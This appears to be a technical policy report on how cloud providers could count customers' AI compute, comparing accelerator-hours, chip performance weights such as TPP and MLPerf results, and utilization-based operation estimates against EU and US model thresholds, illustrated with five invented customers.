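| A | 16,000 × 60 days × 24 | 23.0 million |
| B | 2,000 × 365 days × 24 | 17.5 million |
| C | 4,000 × 365 days × 24 | 35.0 million billed, 11.7 million used |
| D | 7,000 × 60 days × 24 | 10.1 million |
| E | 8,000 × 60 days × 24 | 11.5 million at this provider |

C has the largest total, although its chips are idle most of the time. A threshold of 20 million billed hours would put C in the top tier with A. If the provider counted used hours instead, C would drop to about E's level. Billed hours suit a rule that limits access to compute, but they would mislead a regulator who wants to know how much training C could already have done.

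B has an eighth as many chips as A but logs about three-quarters as many accelerator-hours, because it runs them all year. E logs half as many accelerator-hours as A, although the two did the same work. D has the lowest total only because its chips are faster.

### Auditing the count, and changing it

The best reason to use accelerator-hours is that they already appear on invoices, which customers check because they have to pay them. Counting them requires no assumptions about how fast the chips ran or what software the customer used.

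An outside auditor could also check a provider's totals against its number of chips, which the auditor could confirm from delivery records. A provider with 100,000 accelerators has 876 million accelerator-hours a year, so its customers' allocated hours cannot add up to more than that. Hours the provider left out would look like unsold capacity, but if those chips had been drawing full power, the auditor could ask who was using them.

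A customer controls how many accelerators it rents, for how long and of what type. At AWS's B200 price, an extra million accelerator-hours would cost about $10.6 million. Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026) reported the year's second price increase for prepaid blocks, which took the newer B300 to $14.04 an hour. Few customers would want to look bigger unless a higher tier came with some advantage.

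Lowering the count is easier. C could save money by returning its chips when it doesn't need them, though it might not get them back when it needs them again. Returning them would make the figure more accurate, since the provider could then rent them to someone else. C could also split its purchases among accounts or resellers, which would lower the count for each one, but a training run works best on a single well-connected cluster.

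Choosing faster chips has no such drawback. If A did the same training on chips twice as fast, its total would fall from 23.0 million hours to about 11.5 million, and it could finish in 30 days. Developers want faster chips anyway, so a threshold of 20 million hours would miss more training runs with each new generation of hardware, even if nobody tried to avoid it.

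## Chip performance weights

A provider can account for differences in chip speed by multiplying each accelerator-hour by a weight before adding up the hours. Without weights, a million hours on Amazon's Trainium2 and a million hours on Rubin, Nvidia's newest accelerator, count the same in the total for a customer that rents both, although the Rubin chips could do about 13 times as much arithmetic.

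A chip's weight can come from its score under US export rules, its theoretical peak speed in one number format, or its speed in a test. Export scores and peak speeds give the same result for customers A and D but differ for the newest chips, and test results often differ from both.

### Total processing performance

Export officials need a single score to decide which chips require a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines one, total processing performance (TPP):

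TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-accumulate computations per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is the basic step in multiplying large tables of numbers. The formula includes a 2 because datasheets conventionally count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed on the datasheet. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers multiplied.

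Multiplying by the bit length makes different number formats comparable. A chip can usually do twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long, so its score stays the same. In the rule's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with either 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

To keep scores consistent, the rule's technical notes specify that if a chip's score differs between formats, the highest one counts. The calculation uses the highest speed the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, and the scores of all the processing units on a chip are added together.

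Nvidia's published peak for the H100 is 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. For the B200 it is 4,500 trillion, which gives 36,000. One B200 counts as about 2.27 H100s. To convert a customer's hours to H100-equivalent hours, the provider multiplies the hours on each type of chip by that chip's TPP, divides by the H100's TPP, and adds up the results.

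Customer D's 10.1 million B200 hours convert to about 22.9 million H100-equivalent hours. The other four customers all rent H100s, so their totals do not change. D therefore moves from the smallest total of the five to almost the same total as A, which has 23.0 million. Any threshold that includes A will now probably include D, which could train much the same model as A.

Weights also remove the ambiguity over what counts as one accelerator. A B200 package scores 36,000 and each of its two dies scores 18,000, so D's total is the same whether the provider counts packages or dies, as long as the score and the count use the same unit.

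However, the same chip model can have different scores in different servers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* gives Rubin's 4-bit training speed as 35,000 trillion operations per second, 3.5 times that of a Blackwell chip in Nvidia's GB200 rack. That implies 10,000 trillion for the Blackwell chip, and so a TPP of 40,000. The Blackwell chip in this rack is a B200 running somewhat faster than it does in an ordinary eight-chip server. If D's chips were in such racks, D's total would be 25.5 million, more than A's.

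### Scores of current chips

The table gives the manufacturers' published peak speeds, in trillions of operations per second, and the TPP calculated from them. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can exchange data with its main memory.

| Chip | 16-bit peak | 8-bit peak | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1,979 | 15,800 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 1,979 | 15,800 | 4.8 |
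| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8 |
| Nvidia GB300 (per accelerator) | 2,500 | 5,000 | 60,000 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 140,000 | 22 |
| Google TPU v6e | 918 | 1,836 | 14,700 | 1.6 |
| Google TPU v7 | 2,307 | 4,614 | 36,900 | 7.4 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 667 | 1,299 | 10,700 | 2.9 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 671 | 2,517 | 20,100 | 4.9 |

None of these figures includes the speedup from sparsity. Some chips can skip multiplications by zero, and if a developer has set half the numbers in a table to zero in a regular pattern, an H100 can process the table up to twice as fast. Nvidia advertises the doubled speed, 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H100, though most models are not prepared this way. The 2023 rule excludes the speedup from TPP by counting only "dense" tables, in which the chip performs every multiplication.

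The advertised sparse figure is no longer always double the dense one. NVIDIA's Rubin datasheet of June 2026 lists 4-bit speed as 50,000 trillion operations per second for inference and 35,000 trillion for training, and identifies the inference figure as sparse only in a footnote. A provider that used the inference figure would calculate a TPP of 200,000 instead of 140,000.

For many chips, a provider can estimate the 16-bit speed in trillions of operations per second by dividing TPP, the performance score used in export controls, by 16. This gives about 989 for the H100 (TPP 15,800), 2,250 for the B200 (36,000), and 2,307 for the TPU v7 (36,900).

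It fails for three chips in the table:

- **GB300:** TPP divided by 16 gives 3,750, but the 16-bit speed is 2,500. The chip is three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, so its TPP comes from the 4-bit format.
- **Trainium3:** the result is 1,258, but the actual speed is 671, because the chip is almost four times as fast at 8 bits as at 16.
- **Rubin:** the result is 8,750, but the actual speed is 4,000, for the same reason.

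All three errors are overstatements, because TPP always uses the format with the highest score. For a job that runs entirely in 16-bit numbers, TPP overstates the available arithmetic by a factor of 1.5 on a GB300 and about 2.2 on Rubin. TPP can't be too low for a dense job in any format, as long as the manufacturer has published the chip's true peaks.

### H100-equivalents

Researchers often express a mix of chips as a number of H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database from a research group that tracks AI trends, divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed, without sparsity, by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million TPU v7s therefore count as 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and because a number of familiar chips is easier to grasp than a total in operations per second. It chose 8 bits because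 it understands that major AI developers now train in 8-bit formats, and that these formats are also common in inference.

A provider could apply the same ratio to hours. For D, the 8-bit ratio is 4,500 to 1,979, or 2.27, which equals the TPP ratio. Epoch AI notes that the choice of format usually doesn't change such ratios.

For the newest chips, the H100-equivalent depends on the measure used. A GB300 equals 2.5 H100s by 8-bit speed and 3.8 by total processing performance (TPP). Rubin equals 8.8 H100s by either of those measures but only 4.0 by 16-bit speed. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) measured performance at 16 bits, so a regulator cannot directly compare its figures with Epoch AI's. Any rule written in H100-equivalents would have to specify the number format.

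The definition of a performance weight should specify whether the operations use floating-point numbers or integers. The Rubin datasheet lists 17,500 trillion operations per second for 8-bit floating-point numbers and only 250 trillion for 8-bit integers. A provider that mistakenly used the integer figure would count a Rubin as an eighth of an H100.

Older or more specialized chips may not support 8-bit numbers. For these, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) uses the 16-bit speed instead. If the provider still divides by the H100's 8-bit speed, a chip that matches the H100 at 16 bits counts as half an H100, whereas under TPP it would count as a whole one. The lower figure is fair for a customer whose software could have used 8-bit numbers on an H100, but too low for one whose software needs 16 bits.

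### Measured speed

Epoch AI calls its measure an imperfect proxy, because real performance can differ from a chip's specifications. The alternative is to time different chips on the same job. MLPerf, a set of standard tests run by the industry body MLCommons, does this for training by measuring how long a system takes to bring a model to a target accuracy.

NVIDIA (2026) reported the results of the latest round, MLPerf Training v6.1, on November 16. On DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, 1,024 Rubin chips finished in 4.14 minutes and 1,024 GB300s in 8.03 minutes. That is about 71 accelerator-hours against 137, so one Rubin did the work of nearly two GB300s. On the other six tests, Rubin was 1.6 times as fast as the GB300 for two small language models, 1.5 times for an image generator and for adjusting an existing language model, and 1.4 times for a recommender system and for reinforcement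 learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers.

The previous round allows a similar comparison one generation back. Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA Blackwell Sweeps Every MLPerf 6.0 Benchmark With No Competition In Sight* that chips in GB300 racks were up to 60% faster than those in GB200 racks. The table compares these results with the ratios expected from peak speeds.

| Weight | One Rubin, in GB300s | One GB300, in GB200s |
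|---|---|---|
| 16-bit peak | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 8-bit peak | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| TPP | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| MLPerf Training | 1.4 to 2 | Up to 1.6 |

Compared with the test results, the 8-bit peak overstates Rubin's useful speed relative to the GB300 by a factor of at least 1.75, and it misses the GB300's gain over the GB200 completely. The 16-bit peak is the closest match for Rubin, but it also misses the GB300's gain. TPP is 17% to 67% too high for Rubin and close to the best result for the GB300.

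Lower-precision formats explain much of the gap between peak and actual training performance. A chipmaker can raise the peak cheaply by adding arithmetic units for low-precision numbers, but a training job speeds up only in the steps that can use them. Some steps need higher precision to keep the model accurate, and the chips still have to move data through memory and over the network. IFP, a US think tank, wrote that the advantage of Nvidia's Blackwell generation could grow if developers learned to use its low-precision features. It thought some might do so in 2026 but had seen no evidence that any had done so at scale.

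In the MLPerf Training v5.1 benchmark, in November 2025, Nvidia trained a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 using 4-bit numbers for part of the work. It reported that 2,560 Blackwell chips were three times as fast as the same number of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100. Performance per Blackwell chip had risen by 42% since the previous round, because of better software and the 4-bit format.

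That improvement is a serious problem for benchmark weights, because the reported figures imply that a Blackwell chip was equivalent to about 2.1 Hoppers in one round and 3 in the next, with no change to the hardware. Customer D would have 21 million H100-equivalent hours under the earlier weight and 30 million under the later one. Customer A has 23.0 million, so D would be smaller than A or almost a third larger, depending on which round the regulator used. Weights based on peak speed put D between 21 and 30 million.

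The comparison is also slightly unfair to the older chip, since Nvidia compared the new Blackwell result with its previous Hopper submissions. If Hopper had also gained from newer software, the true ratio would be below 3. Rubin's ratios may also change as software improves. These were its first MLPerf training results, and Nvidia has already rerun three of the tests faster with newer software, though MLCommons has not verified the reruns. If Rubin gained 42% and the GB300 did not improve, the measured range would become 2 to 2.8, which includes TPP's 2.3.

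Manufacturers' forecasts are a poor substitute for tests. The Rubin datasheet projects that training will need a quarter of the chips that a GB200 rack needs, but chaining the best MLPerf results gives a little over three times the speed per chip.

A regulator would also have trouble finding a result for every chip. Google (2026) published ten results in the November round, using its seventh-generation TPUs and Nvidia chips, but only Nvidia's platforms had results on all seven tests. Nvidia chips accounted for 80% of the submissions in the main category. For inference, The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) found the April results of Nvidia, AMD and Intel only partly comparable, because the companies tested different models, scenarios and system sizes.

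The tests also change. The large Llama model on which Nvidia compared Blackwell with Hopper in 2025 is not among the seven tests in the latest round. To express a Rubin chip's performance in H100s, a regulator would have to multiply ratios from different rounds and models, and each step would add error.

Benchmarks are still useful for checking the other weights. They show that TPP has so far overstated the newest chip's training speed by less than a factor of two. That error is modest if most customers are far from the threshold, as Egan and Heim expect.

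### Jobs limited by memory

Some jobs are limited by memory bandwidth rather than arithmetic speed. To produce each token of an answer, a language model normally has to read its parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters stored as 8-bit numbers occupies 70 GB. An H100 can read that much about 48 times a second, so a single user can get at most about 48 tokens a second. The arithmetic for those tokens takes well under 1% of the chip's peak arithmetic speed. An H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) but can read the model about 69 times a second.

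Providers reduce the waste by answering many users at once, so that one pass through the parameters can serve all of them. But each conversation also takes up memory. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX InferenceXv3* describes how AI agents, which accumulate a lot of text over long tasks, strain a chip's memory capacity. The software then has to move some data to slower storage and back.

TPP and 8-bit peaks miss much of the progress in running AI agents. According to the measurements behind Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that Rubin does more than ten times as much agent work per watt as the previous generation. This is the manufacturer's figure and is per watt rather than per chip, but it far exceeds the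 gain in training, which is at most twofold.

More conventional inference tests show a smaller gain. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (September 2026) reported that 72 Rubin chips were 95% faster than GB300s, close to the best training result, and that Nvidia's software had raised performance by up to 1.6 times since the April round. The right weight for an hour on a Rubin therefore depends on the customer's workload, which the provider's bill doesn't show.

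The January 2026 US rule on chip exports to China suggests that officials no longer trusted TPP alone. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case license review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. The rule names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Total memory bandwidth is the combined rate to all of the chip's memory, inside or outside the package, except remote memory that the rule already counts as part of the chip's network connections.

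The bandwidth limit excludes no chips in the table of current chips that the TPP limit doesn't already exclude. It is probably meant to stop manufacturers from designing chips with modest arithmetic performance and very fast memory. Nvidia had already sold such a chip, the H20, which it designed for China after the 2023 rule. The H20 had about 15% of the H100's TPP but could read its memory about 20% faster. If a provider weighted hours by TPP, an hour on an H20 would count as about a seventh of an hour on an H100, although a customer serving a popular model might get nearly as much work from the H20.

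The Bureau had already added a second measure in its 2023 rule, which also controls chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if they have enough performance per unit of area, presumably because a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips. An applicant under the January rule must also report the speed of the chip's network connections, the capacity of its built-in memory and its peak power use.

An export license can use two limits because a chip has to pass both. Two measures are harder to combine into a weight, which must be a single number before a provider can add up hours. A provider could instead keep a second total based on memory bandwidth, with its own threshold. By that measure a B200 counts as 2.4 H100s, and D has 24 million hours. This is close to the TPP result because Nvidia raised processing speed and memory bandwidth by similar amounts between the H100 and the B200. The second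 total would therefore add almost nothing for customers on those two chips. It would matter more for customers on H200s, whose total would be 43% higher than under TPP.

One total in TPP is probably enough for a rule meant to find large training runs, because chips with slow arithmetic are a poor choice for training even if their memory is fast. The case for the second total is stronger if the rule also tries to limit inference.

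### Keeping the weights up to date

Each new chip needs a weight before customers start renting it. With TPP, a provider can calculate the weight as soon as the manufacturer publishes a datasheet, and another provider using the same datasheet will get the same result. The published figures may still change; Nvidia, for example, marks its Rubin specifications as preliminary.

Google and Amazon have a conflict of interest in reporting chip speeds because they both design chips and rent them out. A provider that understated the speed of its own accelerator would make its customers' compute use look smaller and avoid some checks. But it would also lose sales, because customers want to know how fast the chips are. The provider could get around this by privately giving customers more detail than it publishes.

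The January rule addresses a similar problem by requiring an independent US laboratory to confirm a chip's specifications before export. The laboratory can test a sample of its choosing from each batch, and it may not have a financial interest in any party to the sale. A regulator could require one such test for each new type of chip that a provider rents out, which would be far less work than testing every shipment.

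Public databases could be a starting point. Epoch AI maintains data on more than 180 accelerators and updated it in November 2026. But a private research group can change its method whenever it finds a better one, and a legal threshold should not change as a result. The regulator would do better to publish its own dated table with a named number format and add a row for each new chip.

The regulator should not change a chip's weight once providers have started counting hours with it. If the regulator had raised the B200's weight from 2.1 to 3 halfway through the year, customer D could have crossed a threshold of 25 million hours without renting another chip. The regulator could still use benchmark results to set the weights of later chips, because customers would not yet have bought hours on them.

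## Estimated operations

Accelerator-hours, weighted or not, measure how much computing a customer had access to. Lawmakers have mostly written their thresholds for AI models in operations, which measure how much arithmetic went into a model. The European Union's AI Act uses 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two laws on developers of frontier models, use 10<sup>26</sup>. To compare a customer with these numbers, a provider has to convert hours into operations:

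Operations = accelerator-hours × 3,600 × theoretical peak × utilization

The factor of 3,600 converts hours to seconds, because a chip's peak is given in operations per second. The provider does the calculation for each type of chip and adds up the results. Customer A had 23.0 million chip-hours on H100s, which have a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second. If the chips had run at that peak throughout, they would have performed 8.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. At a utilization of 35%, they performed 2.9 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

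The provider knows the hours from its bills and can look up the peak performance on a datasheet, although it may have to guess the number format. Neither source gives the utilization. A customer's total is therefore identifiable only once someone has chosen a utilization figure, although Egan and Heim call it "easily identifiable" because providers bill by the hour.

The choice of inputs affects even published estimates. Heim and colleagues write that a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilization. With the 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second, the formula gives about 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations for that cluster, and about 38,000 H100s would be enough for 10<sup>26</sup>.

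### Which utilization

Cloud companies and engineers use "utilization" for at least three percentages, and only one of them belongs in the formula. Customer C, for example, reserves its 4,000 H100s all year, so the provider's sales staff would call them 100% utilized. Programs run on them a third of the time, so monitoring software would report a GPU utilization of about 33%. If the chips perform 35% of their peak arithmetic while a program is running, they average about 12% of peak over the year.

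At 100%, the formula gives C as about 1.25 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which appears to cross the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. At 33%, it gives 4.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The chips actually performed about 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, an eighth of the first figure.

Engineers also disagree about which arithmetic to include. To save memory, a training program often discards intermediate results and recalculates them later, so the chip performs some operations twice. When Google trained its PaLM model on 6,144 TPUs in 2022, it reported a utilization of 46% without the repeated arithmetic and 58% with it.

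### Evidence from training runs

Few developers publish enough to calculate utilization for a whole training run. Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 language model, reporting about 30.8 million H100-hours and 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. At the H100's peak 16-bit speed, those hours would have allowed 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so utilization was about 35%. The two reported numbers are independent, because Meta could calculate the operations from the model's size and the amount of training data, without using the hours.

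Meta also measured speed during training, on up to 16,000 H100s, and got 38% to 43% of the 16-bit peak. The figure for the whole run is probably lower because the cluster lost time to breakdowns. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in one 54-day period. A provider would bill for much of the lost time, so the lower figure is the one to use with billed hours.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same arithmetic speed but slower links between chips. It reported 2.66 million accelerator-hours and 14.8 trillion tokens for the main training run. It did not report total operations, but an outsider can estimate them from the model's design. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter in use. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, run the model forward, and the other four work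 out how to adjust the parameter. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, so the total is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That is 35% of what the chips could have done in those hours at their peak 16-bit speed.

The match with Llama is partly a coincidence. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak is twice as high, and it used only about 17% of that peak. The 35% estimate also leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. For the same training speed, DeepSeek's 2025 paper about V3's hardware reported 39% of the 16-bit peak with attention included, and 44% when it also counted comparisons with later tokens, which the model doesn't use.

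Some runs do better. ByteDance reported 55% in 2024 for a language model with 175 billion parameters on 12,288 Nvidia chips. But companies usually publish such figures to demonstrate their engineering skill, and a customer with less experience, or with many small jobs instead of one large one, will probably do worse.

These runs also used older chips, but the MLPerf tests of November 2026 allow a rough check on newer ones. Nvidia's Rubin trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as a GB300, and its 16-bit peak is 1.6 times as high. If the GB300 ran at 35% of its 16-bit peak, Rubin ran at 31% to 44% of its own. As a share of the 8-bit peak, utilization would have fallen from 17.5% on the GB300 to 7% to 10% on Rubin.

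The 16-bit peak is therefore the steadier basis for an assumed percentage, but it isn't completely reliable. The GB300 has the same 16-bit peak as the chips in a GB200 rack but was up to 60% faster in tests, so the right percentage for the GB300 is up to 1.6 times as high.

### Evidence from inference and mixed use

Utilization is usually lower for inference. DeepSeek reported that its online service used an average of about 1,800 H800s over one day in February 2025, processing 266 billion new input tokens and generating 168 billion output tokens. A forward pass takes two operations per token for each parameter in use, or about 3.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations for the day. The chips could have performed 1.55 × 10<sup>23</sup> at their 16-bit peak, so utilization was about 21%, or somewhat more with attention included.

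DeepSeek moved chips to other work at night, when it had fewer users. Customer B keeps all its 2,000 chips on the same service around the clock, so its figure could well be lower than DeepSeek's. In the Alibaba cluster, half of the jobs that answered live requests had a core activity of 6% or less, so they could not have used more than 6% of the chip's peak arithmetic.

Outsiders often assume much more. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov says he had been using 60% to 70% to estimate the cost of running Anthropic's Claude models, but now guesses about 40%. These figures are attempts to fit a model's price to its likely size, not measurements.

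Mixed clusters lose further time between jobs. In the academic cluster that Lei and colleagues studied, GPUs were active for 61% of the allocated time in longer jobs. Even if every job reached 35% of peak while active, the average over allocated time would be 21%. An AI company would probably leave fewer chips idle. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an illustrative example of what AI companies might disclose, in which idle chips make up 7% of a company's computing power.

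Large customers therefore plausibly average about 10% to 60% of the 16-bit peak over all the hours they pay for. Customers who hardly use their chips will be below this range.

Operations have one advantage over accelerator-hours for inference. A provider can calculate them for customers who pay per token without deciding who is responsible for its idle chips. It knows how many tokens it processed and, if it runs the model itself, how many parameters the model uses. A customer who bought a trillion tokens from a model the size of V3 would account for about 7.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, less than 1% of the EU threshold.

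### How the errors carry through

The formula multiplies its terms, so an error in any one term changes the result by the same factor. If utilization is between 10% and 60%, the estimate for customer A is between 8.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 4.9 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which ranges from below the EU threshold to almost five times the threshold. The error doesn't average out across A's 16,000 chips, because they are all running the same job and share the same error.

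If a provider mistakenly combined the 8-bit peak with a 35% utilization figure based on 16-bit peaks, its estimate would be twice as high on an H100 and 4.4 times as high on Rubin.

The thresholds do not determine which number format to use. A law that sets a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations without specifying the length of the numbers counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. Customers A, B, C and D would all be above 10<sup>26</sup> if the provider assumed that every chip ran at its 8-bit peak, but only C would be if it assumed the 16-bit peak.

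How much these errors matter depends on how many customers are near the threshold. Egan and Heim expect few. But *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10<sup>26</sup>. About half of the models above the EU threshold would then be within a factor of ten of it. With a sixfold uncertainty, it would be unclear whether many of their developers had crossed the threshold.

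Suppose a provider assumes 35% for every customer and the true figure is between 10% and 60%. Any customer whose estimate is between 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> could actually be above or below 10<sup>25</sup>. A, B, D and E are all in that range.

### Choosing a figure for utilization

A provider can assume that every chip ran at its peak, assume the same percentage of peak for every customer, or measure utilization with the counters on the chips. The table compares the results in units of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, using 16-bit peaks. The last column uses assumed counter readings of 35% for A, D and E, 35% for C during the third of the year when it uses its chips, and 20% for B.

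| Customer | Full peak | Standard 35% | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.2 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| B | 6.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| C | 12.5 | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| D | 8.2 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| E | 4.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

An estimate that assumes full peak performance can't be too low if the provider uses the right number format. For customers in the plausible range, it will be 1.7 to 10 times too high, so it is a poor measure of what a customer did. It is still a good way to show that a customer stayed below a threshold. A, B, D and E could not have reached 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 16-bit numbers even with perfect software, so the provider can rule them out without reading any counters. The estimate can't rule out any of the five customers at a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, because they all exceed it at full peak.

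A standard percentage gives more realistic totals but no new information about any particular customer. It multiplies everyone's weighted hours by the same number, so the customers stay in the same order, with C first. At 35%, a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations is equivalent to about 80 million H100-hours. A regulator that intends to fix the percentage could just as well write the threshold in hours, which providers and auditors can check.

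The regulator would also have to pick the utilization percentage to assume. If actual utilization ranges from 10% to 60%, assuming 35% makes some estimates 3.5 times too high and others 1.7 times too low. Assuming about 24% limits the error to a factor of about 2.5 in either direction. A regulator that worries more about missing a large customer than about burdening a small one should choose a higher figure.

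Of the three methods, only measurement reduces the estimate for C to its actual compute volume, but the provider has to read the right counter. Heim and colleagues suggest adding up the utilization of the chips' cores and multiplying by each core's peak capacity. This could give a figure that is far too high, because a core waiting for data counts as active. If A's cores were active 90% of the time but performed 35% of their peak arithmetic, the estimate would be 2.6 times the true figure. Tensor activity is a better basis and was only about 15% off in Nvidia's test.

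As a simpler compromise, the provider could use power readings to identify and leave out idle hours, then apply the standard 35% to the rest. This lowers the estimate for C to 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the same as full measurement. The estimate for B improves much less, because B's chips are busy but perform little arithmetic. Dean and Larsen also have AI companies estimate idle compute separately, but in H100-equivalent hours, which they don't convert to operations. They argue that thorough auditing could limit the error in a company's disclosure to about 6%, which is far lower than any conversion with an assumed utilization could guarantee.

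A provider could combine these methods by using full peak to clear most customers and reading counters only for the rest. With a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>, it would have to read counters only for C.

### The European method

Developers of AI models face the same estimation problem under the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A developer must notify the European Commission's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold. (The Act calls developers "providers", but they are the customers of the compute providers that rent out the hardware.)

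An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) sets out two ways to estimate training compute. A developer can track how much it used its GPUs, or it can calculate the operations from the model's architecture, as in the estimate for DeepSeek-V3. Either estimate must be accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A developer that reports 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations should therefore have used between 0.7 and 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* adds that developers must keep records of how they made the estimate.

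The 30% margin is wide enough to cover honest differences between the two methods. PaLM's chips performed about 25% more operations than the model needed because they repeated some arithmetic, so a developer in that position could report either number and stay within the margin.

Developers can meet this standard because they know how fast their own training ran. A cloud provider that assumed 35% utilization would meet it only for customers whose true utilization was between about 25% and 45%. Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3 are in that range, ByteDance's run is above it, and B and C are below it. A regulator that wanted the same accuracy from cloud providers would have to require them to measure utilization or get the figure from the customer.

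### One model and a whole customer

The legal thresholds apply to the training of one model, but the provider's total covers everything the customer ran. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes the EU count as including all computing that contributes directly to setting a model's parameters, such as the main training run, the generation of synthetic training data and later fine-tuning. The provider's hours also include experiments on models that the developer abandons and answering users' questions, neither of which seems to count toward the EU total.

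An AI company's total compute can be much larger than the compute it uses to train any one model. A customer that rented 100,000 H100s for a year and ran them at 35% of their peak speed would perform about 1.1 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, eleven times the threshold in the US state laws, but might never train a model that crosses that threshold.

Anthropic's recent disclosures suggest that such customers exist. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. He added that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high, and he attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*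 (2026), he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without a single training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

Nesov's revision shows how an outside estimate can go wrong. He had guessed that Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 8-bit numbers, on the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s. He now thinks Anthropic used the equivalent of about 25,000 H100s and trained in 16-bit numbers. If these models are among those below 10<sup>26</sup>, as he believes, his first figure was at least three times too high. He also notes that the phrase "most of the Claude models" does not rule out that the largest ones, Fable and Mythos, used more.

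A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, but it can overestimate the compute used for any one model if it adds all of the customer's usage together. According to 机器之心, Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A developer's total can therefore be very large even when each model uses a modest amount.

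Adding up all of a customer's compute is useful for customer checks because it would find frontier developers even if they stay below 10<sup>26</sup> operations per model. A provider that looked only for individual runs of that size would miss them. But a regulator can't use the total to determine whether a particular model has crossed a legal threshold.

A regulator also should not use a model threshold to define a customer tier. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the compute threshold in rules for large developers to 10<sup>25</sup>. Applying that threshold to a customer's total use would put all five invented customers in the top tier, including B, which trains nothing. Subtracting inference would take B out of the top tier, but the provider would need to know which hours were inference.

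The case for a low threshold is stronger if crossing it has mild consequences. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that regulators should use compute to identify models that deserve a closer look, through notifications and then risk assessments, but not to decide which safeguards a developer needs. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of two does less harm if it leads to a closer look than if it triggers a ban.

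### What the customer can change

Training a given model takes roughly the same number of operations whether the software is fast or slow, so a measured count treats efficient and inefficient customers alike. Assuming a standard utilization percentage makes the efficient customer look smaller. For example, if two customers each perform 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations on H100s, one at 60% utilization and the other at 20%, they need 14 million and 42 million H100-hours. A provider that assumes 35% utilization for both would estimate 1.75 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 5.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

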